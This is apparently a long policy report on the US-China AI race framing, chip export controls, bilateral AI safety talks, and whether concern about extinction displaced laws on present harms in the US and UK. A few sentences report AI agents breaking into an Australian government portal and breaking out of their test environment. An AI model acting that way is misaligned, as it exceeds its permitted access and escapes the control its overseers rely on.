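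In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang used the same premise to argue against an all-out race. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They warned that any country that sought dominance through superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by hacking and if necessary by bombing data centres. They called this threat "mutual assured AI malfunction" and thought it could deter everyone from trying. They still wanted the United States to compete by making more of its own chips and drones, and to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states.

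In January 2025 Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Wang, who by November 2026 was Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay doubting that people could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Representative Ansari reposted the essay as a reason to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, so at least in her case a warning led to a call for restraint.

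### Safety advocates against the race

Many of the people most worried about extinction reject racing outright. The 2023 pause letter criticised an "out-of-control race" between laboratories. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, responded to Amodei in October 2024 with the essay *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that nobody knows how to control AI that surpasses people, so a race to build it is a suicide race whichever country wins. He wanted each government to impose safety standards on its own companies for its own protection and to pursue controllable AI tools. Yudkowsky and Soares see no benefit in building superintelligence first because they expect it to kill everyone no matter who builds it.

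Other scholars doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies catastrophic risk, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the evidence for a Chinese sprint was weak and that American companies and officials used the idea of one to justify their own haste. In 2018, he and Stephen Cave had warned that talk of an AI race could frighten governments into cutting corners even if no race existed.

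Chinese policy gives that view some support. In August 2025 the State Council published "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI across the economy, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend. Its targets include more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. But a month later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named artificial superintelligence as his company's long-term goal, and DeepSeek's founder has said that his company is aiming for general AI. Chinese companies may be racing even if their government mainly wants AI used in places like factories and hospitals.

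### What officials said when they restricted chips

Talk of an AI race was common in Washington well before 2023. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired, advised the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

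Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It said China was using advanced computing to build military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. The concern about weapons of mass destruction was that supercomputers help design nuclear weapons and other arms. Officials did not claim that AI might escape human control. When they tightened the rules in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, they again stressed military uses such as electronic warfare.

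Fear of catastrophe could still have influenced US chip policy before ChatGPT. Some people in Washington had long worried about advanced AI, and a few of them worked on chips. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021, and its founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House that year. CSET's early money came largely from a foundation concerned about catastrophic AI. These people may have helped officials see chips as a point of control, but officials already had strong military reasons to restrict them, and the United States had restricted sensitive exports to China for decades.

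### The AI Diffusion Rule

Concern about catastrophic risk played a larger part in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, whose chip controls divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners faced few limits. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes remained largely cut off. Each other country, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, received a quota of about 50,000 advanced chips for 2025 to 2027. A country could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington, and trusted companies could apply for separate allowances. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward the quota.

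If a middle-group country had put its whole basic quota into one cluster, at the realistic speed of 3.5 x 10^14 operations a second per chip, it could have reached the American threshold of 10^26 operations in about 66 days. The quota would not have stopped the country from training a frontier model once, but it would have made it hard to keep up as training runs grew. This suited the rule's aim of keeping the largest clusters in the United States and close allies. The White House cited the danger that powerful AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance. It also wanted to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through other countries.

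The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 is the strongest example of fear of catastrophe producing a race policy, since officials cited the risk of mass killing to justify quotas on AI chip exports to much of the world. Anthropic supported the rule and asked the government to make parts of it stricter. Nvidia and Microsoft opposed it, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that the quotas would push friendly countries to Chinese suppliers and lose America its lead. Both sides claimed their approach was the better way to beat China.

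The Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, before the quotas took effect, saying that it would have stifled innovation and treated friendly countries as second-tier. The rule therefore had little time to worsen relations, although some governments resented it.

### Chip sales and the 2026 defence bill

Trump has spoken of a race more than Biden did, but he has been more willing to sell chips to China. In April 2025 his administration required licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed itself that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December it agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. That is more than 17 times the quota the Diffusion Rule would have given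 Poland, though the chips are not all equivalent.

None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped H200 shipments to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the chips because it was building its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought China was probably many years behind. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would probably not license hundreds of thousands of training chips for its main rival. The sales suggest that the administration saw winning mostly as gaining market share and keeping foreign developers dependent on American products, the same case Nvidia's Jensen Huang made for them.

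Congress moved the other way, and by early December the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts were due to join the Chip Security Act in the defence bill.

The AI Overwatch Act began as a measure of congressional oversight. Kasanmascheff describes a version that would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip licences, giving Congress time to pass a resolution blocking them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version 42 to 2 in January 2026. Later drafts were stricter. Lau and colleagues describe a November text that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and Eastland reported in December that the bill would block chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months.

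The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies whose companies sell them, notably ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The administration would then have to apply American controls to those companies' sales abroad. Negotiators dropped a ban on servicing machines already in China, so companies could service them with American permission. Neither act was law by December 4.

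The history of these bills helps test the critics' claim. In 2025 Congress considered the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from that year's defence bill, although warnings about superintelligence were by then common. Momentum returned with the Nvidia espionage scandal of November 2026. The Korea Times quotes sponsors who urged Congress to act because of Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping restricted chips reach China. People had also become more worried about dangerous AI after the break-in at Hugging Face, but the sponsors' arguments were about espionage and national security.

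### Who talks about a race

*Mainframes* (2020), a CSET study by Andrew Imbrie and colleagues, analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI published over seven years and counted those that presented its development as a competition. The number of such articles grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell because coverage of the technology grew even faster. Talk of competition was therefore spreading before the extinction statement, but the study cannot show whether the statement later increased it, and newspapers are an imperfect guide to what officials think. To test the critics' claim, researchers would need to check whether politicians who adopted race language in speeches and policy documents since 2023 had first adopted catastrophe language, but such a study is hard to find.

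The evidence from individual documents is mixed. The clearest official echo of Aschenbrenner came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. The commission based its recommendation more on the power of such AI than on the danger of losing control of it. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that it had offered little evidence of a comparable Chinese effort. Congress did not set up the programme.

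Opponents of regulation invoke the race at least as often. In a June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen dismissed the idea that AI would kill everyone and called Chinese dominance the greatest risk. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. A month later OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws and to protect its use of copyrighted text, warning that without that access the race would be "effectively over". In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump said the country was in a race for supremacy and that companies had to be free of cumbersome rules to win it.

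Supporters of chip controls can also argue for them without appealing to extinction. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) justified location checks on chips as a way to stop smuggling and stay ahead of China in computing power.

Bessent came closest to the chain of reasoning that critics describe. He called Chinese AI models dangerous because hackers were using them, and told CNBC that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump said the same day, "whoever wins SI wins." SI stands for "super intelligence", a term the administration borrowed from people who fear extinction and uses for all AI. Officials did use a danger to argue for speed, but the danger was cyberattack by a foreign power. They did not share the fear of extinction, and Trump has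 called the technology "almost completely good".

It is hard to know how much slower the companies would move without any of this. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for customers and investors, and ChatGPT's success in late 2022 gave them a commercial reason to hurry regardless of China. When DeepSeek's cheap model alarmed American investors in January 2025, Trump called it a wake-up call for industry. But competition with China is the usual argument against asking the companies to slow down, and warnings that AI will be decisive make it more persuasive.

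### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Concern about catastrophe has also brought the two governments together. In November 2023 China joined 27 other countries and the EU in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* mentions this precedent in its account of the latest summit.

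The talks lapsed when Trump returned to office and resumed after his visit to Beijing in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cites a Reuters report that officials wanted to discuss the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by their competition. The first session took place that September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it.

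Days later Trump and Xi met in Washington. They agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the talks, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-US AI Dialogue". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists hacking, biological weapons and agents that escape control among the two sides' shared dangers, and mentions that OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government data portal. If such agents got into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an American attack. A hotline could help prevent that, but only if the governments agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call, which Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the article, said were the real questions.

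Bessent said in November that he also expected the governments to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. On November 19 the presidents met again, in Shenzhen, where Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. That promise is weaker than it sounds, because VOA found that no written statement from the talks contained it, and China's own account did not mention military limits. Nobody has explained whether a commander could satisfy it by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike.

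Competition continued throughout. The Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi still met Trump. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes the Chinese trade scholar He Weiwen, who warned that such measures could damage relations if the two sides did not manage them. So far the chip controls have not prevented the safety talks, but neither government has yet been asked to give up anything in those talks.

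Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested in the Straits Times article that Trump felt free to talk because he was confident that the United States was ahead. That fits Aschenbrenner's idea that a lead makes a deal possible. Chinese state media and commentators instead said that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They also expected further American restrictions, which they thought would push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. If they are right, chip controls may delay China now but give it a reason to build an industry that the controls cannot reach.

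Chan thought an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The modest steps were still incomplete in early December. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the governments had set the next round for November 27, but neither government seems to have published a result. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Gilad Abiri (2026), a legal scholar writing in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, wants the two countries to discuss what developers must do before they release a system, a question the US government has not settled for its own companies.

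## Has attention to extinction risk displaced action on present harms?

Warnings about extinction do not seem to have made the public worry less about present harms, and American states have passed far more laws on issues like deepfakes than on frontier safety. The best evidence for displacement is a June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal proposal that never became law. It combined new duties for frontier developers with a three-year override of state rules on AI development, including California rules on copied training data and fake images.

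### The claim as critics made it in 2023

The first evidence cited in the pause letter of March 2023 was a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, replied within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-made content, but thought that fearmongering overshadowed them. They blamed the companies that build and deploy these systems for present harms, including exploited workers, mass copying of other people's data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted rules requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

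*Nature* made a similar case in an editorial that June, urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public judges such risks, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." The editors also complained that alarm about a future doomsday let company executives dominate the discussion of regulation.

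Both texts treat attention as limited, so that attention to extinction risk leaves less for everything else. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into premises and questions its causal steps. Critics say that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, but the paper argues that ChatGPT's success explains the investment more simply, and that the investment may itself have increased fears of extinction. It concedes that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present harms, as could warnings that are entirely abstract and play down what AI already does.

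Displacement could happen in several ways, and the evidence differs for each. People might worry less about discrimination once they start worrying about extinction. Funders might move research grants from present harms to extinction risk. Legislators might run out of time to address present harms, or give up a protection against them to win one against catastrophe.

### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect public concern about those harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not adjust the analysis to fit the results. Some participants saw news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about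 its immediate effects, such as discrimination or misinformation, or about its benefits.

According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, participants were much more worried about immediate harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, than about catastrophe, even after reading about existential threats. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

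The experiments were large enough to detect a fairly small loss of concern. If Hoes and Gilardi divided participants evenly among three experiments and three kinds of headline, each group had 1,200 people, and a comparison of two groups would usually detect a drop of about 0.11 standard deviations. That is roughly a tenth of a point on a five-point scale where answers typically vary by about a point. The experiments could have missed a smaller drop, but it would hardly amount to the distraction critics described.

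A few headlines are a weak test, however, because critics were complaining about years of open letters, summits and interviews. An effect that builds up slowly would not appear in a single survey session. Participants could also say they were concerned about everything at once, since doing so did not require them to give anything up.

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to learn which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything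 as important.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall. It ranked last or second to last for most groups, but fourth of six among 18-to-24-year-olds. One unpopular message lowered the average for mental health, so the ranking partly reflects the researchers' wording.

If warnings of extinction persuade people less than any other message on the list, they are unlikely to be crowding out public concern about jobs and children. This evidence is indirect, because the test measured which messages people prefer, not whether hearing one makes them care less about another. The researchers also campaign for public pressure to regulate AI, including its catastrophic risks. They recommend talking about jobs and children because warnings of extinction do not move people, so their strategy uses concern about present harms to build support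 for policy on catastrophe.

None of this can settle what funders and legislators do. A person can be very worried about both discrimination and extinction, but a foundation cannot give the same million dollars to two projects, and a committee with one free afternoon left cannot spend it on both frontier models and a tenant screening bill. Lobbyists and experts can directly reach the few people who make those choices. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether institutions have shifted their agendas, money and expertise.

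Public opinion may also have mattered least in the years the critics had in mind. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions mostly decide it. In a June 2025 survey of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. That had changed in the United States by November 2026, when Lau and colleagues cited an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

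### Research money

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of all AI research funding into work on catastrophe and work on present harms. Some projects belong in both groups, since a method for explaining why a model gave a particular answer can help expose either bias or deception. The announcements below give only a rough picture.

| Programme | Announced | Amount | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
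| Fairness in AI, from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon | 2019 | $20 million over three years | Bias |
| Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, from two US agencies | 2023 | $20 million over five years | Public trust and participation |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, from the NSF and the funder Open Philanthropy | 2023 | $20 million | Reliability and safety |
| Joint pledge by ten American foundations | 2023 | More than $200 million | Public interest and present harms |
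| AI Safety Fund, from leading developers and donors | 2023 | More than $10 million | Testing frontier models |
| Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety research | 2025 | $40 million | Misaligned AI |
| Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations | 2025 | $500 million over five years | Effects on work, democracy and culture |

The largest sums are for present harms, but the foundations may have planned some of those grants anyway, and the pledges cover advocacy and the arts as well as research. The table also leaves out Open Philanthropy's other grants on AI risk, which total hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade and include its support for policy groups. Companies mostly don't disclose their spending on their own safety teams, which may exceed everything listed.

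Funding for work on extinction risk displaces work on present harms only if the money could otherwise have gone to present harms. Open Philanthropy funds work on catastrophe because its staff consider that risk neglected, and little suggests that it would otherwise have paid for research on biased hiring software. Displacement is more plausible at the NSF, whose budget serves every field. Its fairness programme was ending as its programme on safe systems began, but Amazon and the agency had always planned for the fairness programme to last three years.

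Recent cuts have affected research on both present harms and extinction risk. In 2025 the NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation, because the Trump administration opposed such work. That March, *Wired* reported that the government had told outside partners of its AI Safety Institute to drop "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. Microsoft dismissed an ethics team in March 2023, while it was rushing to put OpenAI's models into its products, and OpenAI dissolved its team on controlling superhuman AI in May 2024. Hostility to regulation and the hurry to sell products explain these decisions better than a shift of concern from bias to extinction.

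The loss of researchers may matter more than the loss of money, but it is harder to measure. *Big bang, low bar* mentions a *Washington Post* article from the summer of 2023 about Stanford and other elite universities, where critics said that students had become obsessed with one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of others. A student who spends years studying misaligned AI cannot spend them on medical algorithms. Nobody has counted how many of these students would otherwise have worked on present harms, and many might have gone to AI companies to work on something else.

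### Legislative time

States have passed far more legislation on deepfakes than on frontier AI. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to figures from the trade group CCIA reported by Broadband Breakfast. CCIA did not divide the bills by subject. States enacted two frontier statutes that year, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a number equal to about 1.5% of the enacted total. By mid-2025, 47 states had passed laws about deepfakes, according to the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia.

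Congress shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI, on subjects including jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. One was mainly about doomsday scenarios. The main AI safeguard Congress has since enacted is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. Congress has passed no law on frontier safety.

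SB 1047 took up much of California's attention in 2024, and counting laws understates the effort that goes into a controversial bill. Even so, Governor Newsom pointed out when he vetoed SB 1047 that he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous month, including rules on election deepfakes, sexual deepfakes and digital copies of actors.

The failure of AB 2930 in the same session fits the critics' account better. The bill would have required companies to test automated decision tools for discrimination. Its author shelved it at the end of August 2024, days after SB 1047 passed, because the Senate had narrowed it to employment. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another frontier AI bill, and two weeks after that he vetoed a bill limiting employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers.

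Displacement is one possible reason, but the number of opponents is a more likely one. A frontier statute binds perhaps a dozen developers, while a rule on hiring software affects every large employer that uses it, along with the software's suppliers. Business groups fought both workplace bills for that reason. Frontier laws therefore seem politically easier to pass, which should worry people who care about discrimination, but this does not show that passing them caused the workplace bills to fail.

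Some legislators have addressed both concerns in one bill. Utah's HB 286 included safety duties and would also have required large developers to publish a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach, Broadband Breakfast reported. The White House opposition described earlier stopped protections against both kinds of harm. The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, told a panel in December that states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to Keith. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

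### The bargain in the Great American AI Act

A trade between protections against catastrophe and protections against present harms is most plausible in negotiations over federal preemption. Technology companies want Congress to override state AI laws, and many Democrats will not agree without getting something in return. Rules against catastrophe are tempting to offer because they affect few companies.

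On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks much like those in SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft also covered incident reports, whistleblowers and outside verification of frontier models, along with workforce training and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

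In return, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call reported the consequences from a document from Trahan's office. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would have been "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the national version. California would also have lost AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarks for AI-generated content. Gebru and her colleagues had asked for training data disclosure and endorsed watermarks in their 2023 reply. The draft would have overridden state versions of both while creating federal duties on catastrophic risk, which makes it the clearest example of the trade critics fear.

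The draft spared state laws on how people use or deploy AI, but developing a model is hard to separate from deploying it. A state might, for example, require companies to test chatbots for dangerous advice to suicidal teenagers before offering them to the public. A company could fix most failures only by retraining the model, so it might argue in court that the law regulated development. In the June letter against the freeze, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states predicted that the industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court".

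In Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights criticized the lack of civil rights protections and warned that faulty systems could shut people out of jobs, housing and health care or even put them in prison. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, also objected, calling preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

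Groups focused on AI safety also objected, refusing to trade away present protections even though the draft offered them much of what they wanted. Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group released the state lawmakers' letter and ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said it did not justify overriding the states, whose laws did more for child safety and consumers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, rated it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but judged it "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption.

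The pressure for preemption also came before proposals to pair it with safety rules. The moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025 would have blocked state AI laws for ten years without creating any federal duties for frontier developers. Without concern about catastrophe, companies might have offered less in exchange for preemption, or nothing. But a bill that pairs preemption with safety rules may win votes that a moratorium alone could not, so the concern could still have helped a bad bargain pass.

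### From the FRONTIER Act to a federal floor

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes three tiers of developer, all of which train models with more than 10^26 operations.

- Every covered developer would publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious safety incidents to a new Commerce Department official.
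- Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years would also publish a safety framework, register, and undergo a yearly audit.
- The top tier, which starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, would hire a licensed verification organisation to judge continuously whether its precautions were adequate.

Counting spending as well as revenue would cover many of the well-funded start-ups that escape SB 53's heavier duties. The official could raise these thresholds by rule. Precautions would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a very profitable model could pass this test and still be dangerous.

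A verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

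The preemption clause became narrower as well. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. General laws would survive, as would rules on deployers and users, protections for minors, and states' own purchasing rules. AB 2013, which concerns training data, appears to fall outside the clause. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented the result as a uniform standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

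One omission from the new bill supports the critics. The June draft covered workers, but the summary of the July bill doesn't mention them. Sponsors split off the part on catastrophe and introduced it first. They may return to the rest, and frontier rules were more urgent that week, just after OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment, but the sponsors still delayed the workforce provisions.

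Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed it. Civil rights and privacy advocates had a further reason for caution, because if a court read "developer" broadly, a company that makes tenant-screening software might argue that a state could no longer require outside bias audits of its product. The summary ties the clause to frontier models and catastrophic risk, so the company should lose, but the outcome would depend on the final wording.

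After the Democrats won Congress, Trahan changed the bargain again. Her November 19 outline adopts "floor preemption", in which federal law overrides weaker state laws but not those that protect people more.

| Version | State laws it would override | State laws it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Rules on developing AI models, for three years | Rules on using or deploying AI |
| July bill | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | General laws; rules on deployers, users, minors and state purchasing |
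| November outline | Weaker state rules in the areas the bill covers | More protective state rules |

Under the November version, California would give up little by accepting a federal law. Trahan would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, as Lau and colleagues relay from Politico. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and by early December Trahan had not published the bill's text. Any bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide that a state law is more protective. A judge could easily rank California's 15-day deadline for incident reports against a shorter federal one, but ranking two different kinds of audit would be much harder.

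### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed a major law on present harms that was later defeated. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI Act in May 2024. It was the first broad state law against discrimination by AI systems, and it covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. The act required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Most businesses using the systems also had to assess their effects, tell people when a system helped decide their case, and offer a way to appeal. Legislators passed the act a year after the statement on extinction, so the publicity around that statement did not stop them.

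Opposition came first from businesses and from Polis himself, who wrote when he signed the act that he had reservations and would prefer a national approach. Technology companies and business groups then lobbied for changes, mainly citing the law's cost. In August 2025, legislators in a special session postponed its start from February to June 2026. That December, Trump singled out the law in an executive order, claiming that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid treating groups differently. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement based on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

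No frontier-safety group is known to have campaigned for the replacement. The nearest connection is Musk, who signed the pause letter and backed SB 1047. His fear of catastrophe may be sincere, but it does not explain a lawsuit against a discrimination law that could have imposed duties on his company. The complaints against that law, about cost, false results and a patchwork of state rules, were the same ones industry and the White House have made against frontier laws.

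Critics could still argue that safety advocates neglected Colorado, since they put their effort into California and New York while Colorado's law was losing support. Their help might have mattered, but the governor, the state's business groups and the federal government would have opposed them. The federal administration kept up the pressure even after Colorado replaced the law. In July, according to Broadband Breakfast, the Federal Trade Commission invited comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal rules, and EPIC replied that the agency has no such power. Colorado's original act never took effect, so nobody learned whether its duties would have reduced discrimination.

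## Did Britain's focus on frontier safety replace binding AI law?

British ministers cited their AI testing institute as a reason not to pass a frontier AI law, but they had decided against a general AI law before the institute existed. They have delayed since then mostly because they wanted economic growth and close relations with Washington. By early December 2026, Britain was testing some of the world's most powerful models, but no British law required developers to provide them.

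Critics argue that a well-funded institute with no legal powers lets ministers appear to be dealing with AI, which relieves the pressure to legislate. They call this substitution. Some want a law on frontier models, and others want one on present harms such as biased hiring software. The evidence of substitution is much stronger for the frontier law.

### From the white paper to Bletchley

In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, the Conservative government proposed leaving AI to existing regulators. Its white paper of March 2023 kept this approach and set out five principles. *Governance of AI*, a 2024 report by the Commons science committee, lists them as safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Regulators in fields such as finance and medicine would apply these principles using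 their existing powers. The white paper came out a week after the pause letter, too soon for the letter to have shaped it.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, began to focus on catastrophic risk from AI that spring. In April his government promised £100 million for a taskforce on large models, which it later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. In May he met the heads of the leading AI companies. Sunak has since become an adviser to Anthropic, but the official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* found no suggestion that he had acted in office in expectation of the job.

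On October 26, 2023, days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and said the government would instead build its own ability to evaluate models. The Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The speech is the critics' best evidence, because Sunak himself presented the institute as the alternative to legislation.

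At the summit, several leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, though they faced no penalty for refusing. *Politico* reported the following April that most of them had not yet given the institute that access. In February 2024, the government offered existing regulators £10 million to build their AI expertise, a tenth of the taskforce's initial funding. That May, the science committee urged the next government to be ready to legislate if existing powers and voluntary commitments proved insufficient.

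### Labour's missing bill

Labour's manifesto of June 2024 promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July but listed no bill. Nine days later, according to UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced work on a plan to use AI for economic growth. In November he told a *Financial Times* conference that a bill would come within a year, making the companies' commitments binding and turning the institute into an independent body.

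The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. That month Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He told the Munich Security Conference that its scientists were studying dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, not deciding what counted as bias or discrimination, and that these had always been its priorities. In a letter to Parliament, Kyle wrote that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves, so the new name did not remove loss of control from the institute's work.

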